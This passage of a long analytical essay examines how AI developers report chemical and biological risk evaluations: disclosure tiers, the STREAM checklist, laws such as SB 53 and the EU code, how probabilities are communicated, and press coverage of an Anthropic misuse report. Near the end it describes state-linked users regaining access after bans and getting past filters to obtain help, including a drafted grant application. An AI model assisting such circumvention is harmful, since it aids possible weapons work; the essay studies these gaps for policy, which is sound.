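Four kinds of information should be shared only with trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other AI developers. These are detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, the techniques used to get the best performance out of a model, and fully specified threat models, which describe who might attack and how. The remaining three should stay with the developer and the few people who need them to reduce the risk. They are training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses that someone could exploit in a model.

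The guidelines concern test results, but most parts of a timeline claim have a place in them:

| Part of the claim | What the public may learn | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The training and AI experience of the people tested | A full account of the attacker |
| Ability | The field, such as virology, and the kind of test | Hazardous tasks, and how they relate to a weapon |
| Baseline | How well people did in the same test | Nothing in particular |
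| Harm | A general risk level, such as "high" | How the harm would come about |
| Probability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Date | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Safeguards | The risk level with and without them | Specific ways around them |

By the same reasoning, companies could publish probabilities and dates. Nearly all the details that the guidelines restrict are about methods, which probabilities and dates don't describe.

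Their proposal to keep the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private seems too cautious. The novice laboratory trial, which the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund, published such details. Without them, no outsider could have noticed how few successes the trial's main result depended on.

The guidelines also allow a developer to share a model's weakness more widely once it has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months. This resembles the coordinated disclosure that software companies use. It works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers but not for open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, and those copies would still have the weakness after 12 months.

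### When the result decides what to publish

Eight of the 18 kinds of information are marked with an asterisk, which means the right group may depend on what the test finds. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but should not if the test shows that the model has an exploitable weakness that could greatly increase the risk. Even a general finding may be too sensitive if it confirms a specific new threat.

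The problem with this rule is that readers can infer something about the results from what a report omits. Suppose 30% of a company's results are worrying, and it names the topics it tested in 90% of reports with reassuring results but only 20% of reports with worrying ones. If a report omits the topics, a reader can calculate a 77% chance that its results were worrying (0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1)).

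This does little harm if the company will announce the overall risk level anyway. It matters more when the gap points to a particular topic or model. A company can avoid the problem by deciding before the test which items to leave out, and leaving them out whatever the result.

Some experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted argued that developers should publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they report that it has one. If the model failed the test, its answers contain little that could help an attacker. Outsiders also have more need to check a claim that the ability is absent, because a developer that is wrong about this may release a dangerous model without safeguards, while wrongly reporting a dangerous ability mostly inconveniences customers.

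I think the argument is right about results but weaker on test questions. A question written around a plausible attack reveals what its author fears, even if no current model can answer it, and a later model may well be able to. A developer could also avoid the higher standard by saying "We cannot rule it out" instead of claiming that its model lacks the ability. It could then publish very little and still follow the rule.

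Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 is the kind of statement the experts had in mind. Beam's developers made another when they assessed their model as having a "Limited" effect on biological weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the settings behind that assessment, including the highest available reasoning effort and a limit of 65,536 tokens per run. It also mentions a stray dollar sign in the required answer format, which the developers removed before marking so that it would not make the models look less capable. Knowing about the dollar sign doesn't help an attacker, but it shows a sceptical reader that somebody checked whether correct answers were being marked wrong.

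### A checklist for outsiders

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a reader needs to judge a chemical or biological test of an AI model. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria. These cover the threat the test concerns, how the developer built and marked it, how hard the developer tried to get good answers from the model, how the model and people scored, and what the developer concluded.

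For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version and a full point for meeting nearly all of the fuller version. The information has to be in the report itself, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere. A high total shows only that the developer has explained its tests well, so a model that failed every safety test could still have a report with a perfect score.

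Several criteria address faults in the announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks the ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one invented example, the test is easier than the real work, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model cannot give expert advice on laboratory problems, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it can.

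Developers should also say what evidence would have led them to a different conclusion, how much time their staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. In another invented example, three of the eight people on a safety team dispute the company's verdict, and the report summarises their reasons. None of this would help an attacker, and readers would learn much more from it than from "cannot rule out".

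McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion in their standard. The standard covers only tests that a model takes by itself, although their paper includes some preliminary advice on trials with human participants.

### How three reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three reports appeared in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed available.

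Together, the three reports did fairly well. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight were fully met. But no single report did nearly as well on any one test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies could therefore have improved their reports considerably by adopting what the others already did.

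Two of the omissions changed what readers would conclude:

- OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's designers recommend a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report named the format it had used but did not explain that it could hide an improvement.
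- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest.

Security can't have been much of a reason for either omission, because the human experts' scores were already public and the recommended version of the virology test became public soon afterwards.

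No developer met the remaining seven criteria. The most important were an example question, full details of how the developer got the best performance out of the model, and a concrete statement of what would have changed the verdict. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not say how they would combine into an overall decision. OpenAI had similar thresholds but kept them internal.

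The three people who assigned these scores also helped write the standard. Two of them usually assessed each test separately before the group settled any differences, and they showed their assessments to the companies before publishing. The larger limitation is that the scores are old. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have scored newer reports in a comparable way, and some practices have improved, as OpenAI's threshold scores for Astra show.

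### Where the guidelines conflict

Both sets of guidelines ask for an example question with the hazardous parts blacked out, so the absence of one from all three reports is hard to explain by disagreement over secrecy. Here is how a developer might redact a question about crop circles:

> A team of [REDACTED] people has one night to make a circle in a field of [REDACTED]. Their first attempt left [REDACTED]. List the three most likely causes, and say how the team should correct each one. *(Sample answer: 250 words, redacted. 54% of the test's questions are easier than this one.)*

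A reader can see that the question is about solving a practical problem, has several parts, and is of about average difficulty, but a prankster learns nothing about wheat.

The guidelines do conflict over threat models. STREAM requires developers to state publicly what type of attacker and misuse they have in mind, and which of the model's abilities would matter. The industry tiers restrict "fully specified" threat models to trusted networks. Developers can follow both if their public threat models are no more detailed than Righetti's classes of attacker. One of STREAM's examples describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, which is enough to show who the developer is worried about.

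*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), about a model from Meta, similarly discloses that some of its tests are private and concern work that "directly map[s] to harmful biological agents" or to deliberate substitutes for them, without describing the work. Its public categories are less helpful. Meta's CB1 concerns medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and its CB2 concerns high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 instead distinguish known weapons from new ones. A reader who sees both companies' models described as "below CB2" could easily think the companies have made the same claim.

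The sharpest conflict is over the techniques that developers use to get the best performance from a model. A low score means little unless the developer tried hard to get a high one, so STREAM calls for reporting the prompts, the tools, the computing limits and any extra training. But a description of how to make a model better at dangerous biology would also help anyone who wants to do so. Many of the industry experts favoured publication, but there was no consensus, so the Frontier Model Forum put these techniques in the restricted group and suggested publishing only general facts, such as how many hours the developer had spent.

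McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for them in the published report. This would improve on Anthropic's private briefings to officials in 2023, because outsiders could question a reviewer who has signed a public statement.

The reviewer should sign a statement specifying which details they saw, whether the developer's methods were as thorough as a capable attacker's, whether they agree with the verdict, and who paid for the review. Signing only "We have seen the details" is nearly worthless.

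*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests more generally that developers should be open about their procedures but need not release test questions still in use. They would disclose, among other things, who wrote the hardest questions, how those people were paid, when someone last updated the test, and whether models may have seen the answers in training. A public test loses its value once its questions enter the training data, so even a developer with no security worries has a reason to keep most questions private.

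*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a "permissive reporting standard" instead of a prescriptive checklist. More companies may adopt a permissive standard, but it also lets them skip items that are awkward to report. The three most notable omissions from the 2025 reports were all items of this kind.

### What secrecy does and does not explain

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers for Epoch AI and concluded that concern about hazardous information was "unlikely to be the full story" behind the missing details. Their best example is Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, or 125%. That makes sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic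 did not publish the range of possible scores, which it could have done without revealing anything about weapons.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this trial for the claim that AI without safeguards gave "substantial assistance" on proxy tasks, and adds that larger studies are needed to confirm such results. A government reading the report would still be relying on a score whose scale the public has never seen.

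Ho and Berg thought that developers had an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a dangerous ability means extra work and delay. They would trust outside evaluators more, though these often lack early access to models and sometimes do not name the models they test. Ho and Berg still largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Opus 4. The evidence neither showed nor ruled out that amateurs could make a weapon with its help.

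Some of the missing evidence is missing for better reasons. Bengio and colleagues describe three:

- **Treaties and national security law.** Researchers who study how AI would help someone develop a weapon, or who publish what they find, may inadvertently break the law or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Classified data.** Governments often classify the relevant information, particularly about how other states use AI. An official and an academic may therefore give very different probabilities, and the official cannot explain why.
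- **Proxy tasks.** These limits are one reason why researchers rely on them so heavily.

Tests also tend to cover one AI system at a time, while an attacker could combine several. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether present tests overstate or understate the risk. Better reporting would not settle that question, because a developer can describe a proxy task fully and still not know how well results on it predict a system's usefulness for making a real weapon. It would, however, help readers tell whether information is missing because nobody knows it or because the company withheld it.

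They also cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. The developers of general-purpose models write the detailed reports, so even perfect compliance with both sets of guidelines would leave most of these tools undocumented.

### Biosecurity experts on secrecy

People who work on biological risks disagree about how much to say, and have argued about it for longer than AI companies have. *How can we manage infohazards in biosecurity?*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects anonymous answers from 11 experts, including government officials, researchers and people who award grants.

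The most cautious of them, Expert 11, worries mainly about attention hazards. This expert points out that in the early 1940s, the very possibility of an atomic bomb was one of the most closely guarded secrets. In Expert 11's view, biosecurity should recruit more specialists but never become a popular movement, and experts should speak publicly only when they can't reach the right people any other way.

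Expert 7 keeps secrets out of courtesy but thinks most are not worth keeping. A few people have gained a great deal of influence by knowing things that others aren't allowed to know. When Expert 7 could check these people's reasoning on other subjects, they were wrong too often to deserve that much trust. Expert 3 found it hard even to learn what problem the field was trying to solve.

Expert 5 argues that exciting stories about killing a billion people from a garage attract attackers, while an honest account of the cost, the delays and the likelihood of getting caught would put them off. If so, a vague and frightening warning about AI may be a worse attention hazard than a precise and sober one. For example, "AI could soon let anyone build a bioweapon" would be more likely to attract attackers than "5% of novices completed three harmless tasks in eight weeks." Nobody has tested how would-be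 attackers respond to either kind of claim, so this is only a plausible guess, but it is a reason to doubt that leaving out numbers is always the cautious choice.

Expert 5 also gives an example of secrecy hindering defence. The people who screen orders for synthetic DNA have to judge whether an order is dangerous, but the government gives them only some of the sequences it considers dangerous.

The experts disagree mostly about whether to discuss threats in general terms, and with whom. They disagree less about publishing instructions for misuse. Expert 1 wants to discuss threats but opposes giving away recipes. Expert 8 complains about being unable to discuss important issues, but is also annoyed by colleagues who find an alarming paper and write another one explaining exactly how to misuse it. Expert 6 already roughly follows the recommended industry tiers, giving national security officials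 facts and details, other biosecurity specialists a more generic account, and the public perhaps nothing about deliberate misuse.

A more serious objection is that secrecy prevents advocates from explaining their reasons. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* is about people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It quotes a mentor of its author as saying that advocates "cannot fully disclose their reasoning for specific policy suggestions", which makes outsiders suspicious and has begun to cause a backlash. Junior researchers then defer to senior ones without knowing the reasons for their views.

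The post's example is a stockpile of high-quality respirators. Buying them for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each. They last around five years, so the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year, excluding storage. A finance minister would reasonably ask what kind of pandemic could justify that, and an honest answer would involve threats that the advocates do not want to describe.

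One commenter replied that advocates should use the least hazardous argument that supports the policy. Natural pandemics justify most preparations, and laboratory accidents justify most of the others. This is good advice for someone who wants a basic stockpile of masks. It is less good when the unstated threat determines how much to buy, because a minister who has heard only about natural pandemics will buy only enough for one. It doesn't help show that AI is increasing the risk, since natural pandemics have nothing to do with AI.

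Developers and forecasters can do better by giving the minister the forecasters' probability, their past accuracy and how far they disagree, instead of the threat model. She can then make a rough decision about the respirators without learning how an attack would work, though she would still have to trust that the forecasters had sound reasons.

Another commenter, who ran a grantmaking programme in biosecurity, admitted that much of what it didn't publish was held back for reasons unrelated to hazards. Writing things up takes time, and openness could complicate relations with donors. Expert 8 notes that governments often avoid accusing others of running weapons programmes for diplomatic reasons. Like Ho and Berg, the commenter and Expert 8 suggest that people should ask why something was left unsaid before they accept "information hazard" as the explanation.

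### What the law requires

Voluntary guidelines have little effect on companies that publish nothing, but a law can make them report. Four of the eight developers in Ho and Berg's review (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had tested their models for biological risk. Anthropic reported ten such tests for Opus 4, which gave its critics far more to examine.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a type the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help in making or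 releasing a biological weapon.

This definition specifies the harm precisely but gives no dates. Its only guide to probability is the phrase "foreseeable and material", which two honest companies could interpret as 0.1% and 10%. The harm it describes is also far smaller than in most of the forecasts. The survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues covered only epidemics that would kill more than 100,000 people, so its 0.3% is not an estimate of the risk that Californian companies must assess.

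The law sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is sensible if the model only repeats a textbook. But a company might also argue that a model which picked out the most promising of a thousand papers had created no catastrophic risk under the law, because the papers were all on the internet anyway.

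Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This partly answers the complaint that outsiders can't tell whether a redaction hides a hazard or a commercial secret. STREAM would also require an independent reviewer to confirm that the reason is genuine, which the law does not.

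New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is higher than California's for casualties and the same for damage. The act would have let companies redact their published safety plans for reasons such as public safety, trade secrets and privacy. But the state's attorney general could have seen a version with only the redactions that federal law required, and so checked what companies had withheld from the public. New York rewrote the act along the lines of California's law before it took effect.

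The European Union comes closest to requiring a timeline claim. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to divide the most serious risks into tiers and to estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and joint forecasts.

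STREAM has a looser version of the same idea. It asks for a tentative prediction of when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold, and accepts a statement that the next release might be close to one. OpenAI's "upcoming AI models" would probably have qualified. Under the European code, a company could give something much more useful, such as this invented estimate:

> We estimate a 10% chance that we will have a model above our current highest biological tier by 31 March 2027, a 50% chance by 31 December 2027 and an 85% chance by 31 December 2028.

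Anyone could score these three probabilities once the dates had passed, as long as the company had also specified in advance which test results would place a model in the higher tier. The code lets each company define its own tiers, so the dates would be hard to compare between companies.

The public may never see developers' estimates of when AI could enable catastrophic misuse. Signatories give their full safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The estimated dates are among the safest parts of those frameworks to release. The AI Office could publish the earliest, middle and latest dates once a year without naming the companies, and a health ministry could compare them with the time it needs to build vaccine capacity.

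## How officials and the public understand stated dates and probabilities

If the EU's AI Office published developers' dates, a health ministry would still have to understand them as the developers meant them. Research in other fields suggests that readers often misjudge probabilities stated only in words and do better when forecasters add numbers.

### Words and numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had written the estimate and approved its wording, and their answers ranged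 from 20% to 80%. This is an anecdote about one small group.

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment on how people interpret the panel's probability words. The panel gives these words fixed meanings, so "very likely" means a chance above 90%. In the experiment, 223 people read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probabilities the panel meant. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the official definitions, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each word. People tended to interpret the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and their interpretations varied with their views on climate change. Printing the range beside each word brought their estimates closer to the official meanings, regardless of their politics.

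In 2014, the same three researchers and a fourth colleague repeated the work with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, and again found the drift towards 50% and the benefit of printed numbers. A number in the sentence therefore works better than a definition in an appendix. OpenAI had put its definition of "High" in a footnote, and news reports soon left part of it out.

American and British intelligence bodies each have a scale that defines their probability words. The American scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the British one from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

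| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

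American analysts call a 42% chance "unlikely" and British analysts call it a "realistic possibility", so allies can misunderstand each other when they use these terms.

A bigger problem is that both scales are too coarse to show large changes in the risk of an epidemic. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on a test. A British analyst would call both figures a "remote chance". On the American scale, 1.5% is "almost no chance" and 0.3% falls below the lowest term. A minister who received only the words would not learn that the risk had risen fivefold. Analysts designed these scales for questions such as whether one country will invade another, and forecasters of rare catastrophes need to give the numbers themselves.

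### Warnings that come to nothing

Forecasters may worry that they will lose the public's trust if they give a precise warning and the event does not happen. The best evidence on this comes from weather warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29%. Distrust is a plausible explanation, though the study did not observe whether people ignored warnings.

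*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. The advice they received was sometimes a false alarm, and the researchers varied how often. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

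This matters for AI because most of the catastrophes that forecasters warn about will not happen, even if the forecasters' probabilities are correct. If a forecaster correctly gives a 20% chance to each of three unrelated dangers, there is about an even chance that none of them happens (0.8³ ≈ 51%). People who remember the warnings as "a substantial risk" may then decide that the forecaster raised three false alarms, while those who remember "20%" have no reason to feel misled.

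These studies concern espionage, climate and weather, so applying them to AI is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for probability words, since nothing about biology should make "possible" easier to interpret. It is weaker for false alarms, because people learn within hours whether a tornado warning was right, while people who hear that AI may enable an attack may wait years. If the attack never comes, they won't know whether safeguards prevented it.

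### The June letter on synthetic DNA

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter with biologists, former security officials and executives of synthetic DNA companies. They asked Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check orders and customers and keep records (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

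The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. They called the evidence on what this means for present threats "genuinely mixed" but thought the trend was hard to dispute. They also saw a "real possibility" that the lack of knowledge that had kept bad actors from biological weapons would "meaningfully erode".

"Real possibility" is very close to the phrase that caused Kent trouble. A British official might take it to mean 40–50%, by analogy with "realistic possibility", while a signatory might have meant 5%. The signatories probably did not agree on a figure. Amodei had been warning about such attacks since 2023, while another signatory, the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, co-wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*, and the vague phrase let both of them sign. The signatories also did not give a date or a baseline, or say how much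 erosion would be "meaningful".

This vagueness did little harm to the proposal, because the signatories also wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Scientists had recognised the danger of unscreened orders for decades, and many suppliers already screened voluntarily. A legislator who thought AI added nothing to the risk could still vote for the bill. The same sentence would be a poor basis for a decision that did depend on how much AI adds to the risk, such as how much vaccine capacity to buy.

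Journalists made the claim stronger. Quartz (2026) wrote that the signatories feared AI was advancing quickly enough to "dismantle" something they had said might "meaningfully erode". The Decoder's headline, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, turned a result on test questions into a claim about teaching beginners. In the Active Site trial, beginners with AI had done no better on the main measure than those without it. According to the headline on Quiroz's Fortune article, the executives warned that AI was "making it too easy to design and create bioweapons", but they had not written that. Quiroz quoted the "real possibility" sentence correctly further down but left out the one about mixed evidence.

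The claim reached the White House without the headlines' exaggerations. On 24 June Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to the director of its science office. He cited the letter itself and quoted the "real possibility" sentence word for word, but he too left out "genuinely mixed". He also cited the 2022 paper about 40,000 possible toxic molecules as one of two "recent studies", without mentioning that nobody had made the molecules.

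Every word Ossoff quoted was accurate, but without the sentence about evidence, a balanced judgement became a plain warning. The signatories could have made the doubt harder to leave out by putting it in the same sentence as the warning. With invented figures, that sentence might begin, "The evidence on present threats is mixed, but we see a 10–40% chance that by 2029..." If the signatories couldn't agree on a range, they could have reported the lowest and highest estimates among them, which would also have shown readers how much they disagreed.

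Ossoff's strongest point did not depend on AI, and only one of his four main questions named it. A May 2025 executive order had given the science office 90 days to revise or replace the government's framework for screening DNA orders. More than 400 days later, he could not tell whether the office had done so. He asked for a written answer by 17 July.

NTI, a security nonprofit whose president signed the June letter, has argued that the executive branch already has a workable screening system for federally funded science and that Congress needs to cover everyone else. Quiroz reported that in February, four months before the letter, two senators had introduced a bill to require screening. Legislators concerned by the letter therefore already had a specific proposal to consider, which is probably more useful to them than a precise probability with nothing to vote on.

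### Five suspicious research projects

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes five cases in which real users' work with the company's models might have supported biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no AI company had published such accounts before. The users were working scientists, several of them linked to state programmes or state laboratories, and Anthropic said they had evaded its controls on who could use Claude.

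Anthropic did not claim that the scientists in these cases intended harm, because the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. It also explicitly declined to make a timeline claim, presenting the cases as evidence "not of the imminence" of biological threats but of state-linked researchers' determination to use its models for work with both peaceful and dangerous applications.

Anthropic was less careful about what it withheld. It said it was leaving out the institutions, the countries and the "specific biological agents or research techniques" involved. It then named the viruses or virus groups in several cases and described the properties the researchers wanted to study or change. It may have meant that it was withholding exact strains, but much of the press repeated the names. An attacker could learn from them which lines of research state-linked scientists were pursuing and which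 ones worried Anthropic, which is an attention hazard. Anthropic had kept its priorities secret in 2025 for this reason.

Anthropic could have made its main points without naming the viruses, by saying that two projects concerned making viruses more dangerous, one concerned how viruses evade immunity, and two concerned toxins. A biologist does need to know a project's subject to judge whether it is ordinary, but she could not judge much without the institution or the research plan.

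### What the headlines added

Some reports mentioned Anthropic's uncertainty about the scientists' motives, and others left it out. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz began with "several potential plots", although nobody had established the intention that a plot requires. Further down, he quoted Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

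Other headlines dropped "possible" and "potential". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* all presented the purpose of the work as known. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, referred to building weapons, but the article described the research as potentially dangerous and its purpose as unclear.

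Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* also left out context when it reported about 35 efforts "with potentially concerning activity". Anthropic had searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts, but said most were ordinary civilian science. A reader of the article would think there were 35 suspicious projects in a month.

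CBS News erred in the other direction. It reported that the cases "provide evidence of capability" but could not show that anyone would use that capability for weapons. Anthropic had written this about laboratory tests of its models, and it offered the cases because they came closer to showing real use.

Some of the exaggeration came from experts. Volz quoted Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, who had read the report before its release. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic did not go that far. Weber may have drawn on knowledge that the company lacked or could not publish, but readers had no way to tell. Asking outside experts to read a warning before publication is good practice, but it would work better if publishers also asked them which of their conclusions go beyond the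 evidence in it.

Some coverage was careful. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reported that Claude had given limited help in one case and that the research had legitimate uses. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quoted the sentence about imminence.

### How much was blocked

Many headlines used the word "blocked", which was too reassuring. By Anthropic's account, Claude gave at least some help in all five cases. In the first case, Anthropic's filters stopped the original requests, but the people running the service that sent them regained access within days of a ban, and Claude later helped edit research material from the same project. In the second, the filters confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the other three, the filters let through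 most of the work, including a complete grant application that Claude drafted in about an hour. Anthropic had designed the filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were professionals doing other work.

The coverage therefore made the scientists seem more clearly malicious, and the safeguards more effective, than Anthropic had claimed. The first error could lead readers to support a ban on research that would have produced vaccines, and the second could lead them to think that filters had solved the problem.

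Anthropic contributed to the confusion by writing that it had "disrupted" the activity in each case, which is easy to read as "stopped". A small table would have helped by listing, for each case, how much help Claude provided, whether the filters acted, whether the user came back, and Anthropic's probability that the work belonged to a weapons programme. An entry such as "limited help, partly filtered, 5%" contains no biological detail and would have been hard to present in a headline as a plot.

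### The response in Washington

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said on the day of the report that the country was relying on AI companies to "voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams. He called on Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI, such as creating biological weapons. His first point describes the report fairly, since only Anthropic had detected the activity and only Anthropic could act on it. The ban would add little to existing law. Quiroz notes that developing a biological agent for use as a weapon has been a US crime since 1989. The ban would also have been hard to apply to these five cases, because nobody had shown that the scientists were making weapons.

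Anthropic concluded that companies should verify their users' identities and institutions, keep enough data to detect misuse, and offer the most advanced biology only to approved users. A law requiring this would address the problem in the report much more directly than a ban on making weapons. Casar's response fits the version of events in the headlines, in which scientists had tried to build weapons and a company had stopped them.

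The same article reports a poll by Data for Progress in which 68% of likely American voters supported Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator exists. This strict policy was popular, but we can't tell from the poll what probability of catastrophe voters had in mind, since someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 60% might both support it.

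A survey of experts has a similar limitation. Bettelheim and Owens report that the Institute for Security and Technology asked more than 100 national security experts about AI and biological weapons. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing one, or will within two to three years. An official deciding whether to act this year needs to know how many thought it already does, which could be 60% or only 10%. Amodei gave the Senate the same two-to-three-year period in 2023, and if experts repeat it in every survey, the date they predict will keep moving later. Asking about one fixed date each year would show whether their expectations had changed.

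Few people in government may be available to check such claims, which would make a warning that only specialists can interpret much less useful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the White House had removed all the staff of its pandemic preparedness office and closed a National Security Council unit on health security. The White House had revived the office that spring as Ebola spread in Africa, but analysts and former officials still described a government drained of expertise.

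### Limited risk, hoax or marketing

In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, the bioengineer Kaelber (2026) wrote that people had taken insiders' warnings about AI as everything from "prescient humility" to "a hoax or marketing stunt". His own view is between these. He thinks AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks and could let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. But he does not think they can invent a virus from nothing, or let anyone make one without laboratory supplies. He concludes that the best defence is to prepare for pandemics of viruses we already know.

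Kaelber cites a success rate as evidence of progress. For one common task in protein design, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. A small team can therefore take on a project that once needed a large one. The figure is useful to the public because it shows how fast the field is moving without explaining how to do anything harmful. It is less relevant to chatbots, since the tools he considers most important are specialised programs for biologists.

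Kaelber counts Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses by computer, among those who are too dismissive. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes Wilke approvingly, but its title is as vague as the warnings it answers. "Probably" could mean 55% or 99.9%, and "any time soon" has no end date. A claim such as "less than a 0.1% chance by the end of 2030" would be easier to check, and a minister could compare it with the forecasters' figures.

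The public-health writer Katelyn Jetelina also judged the present risk limited, in an article reprinted as Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She wrote that AI can help people acquire knowledge faster, but that growing and handling dangerous organisms remains physical work. In her view, it is still unclear how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge and how much in laboratory skill. Although she was trying to calm people down, she introduced Anthropic's five cases by writing that people were "already trying to use AI to do harm", and she repeated the headlines' description of one project as a system for making toxins more harmful. According to Anthropic, that project's stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines.

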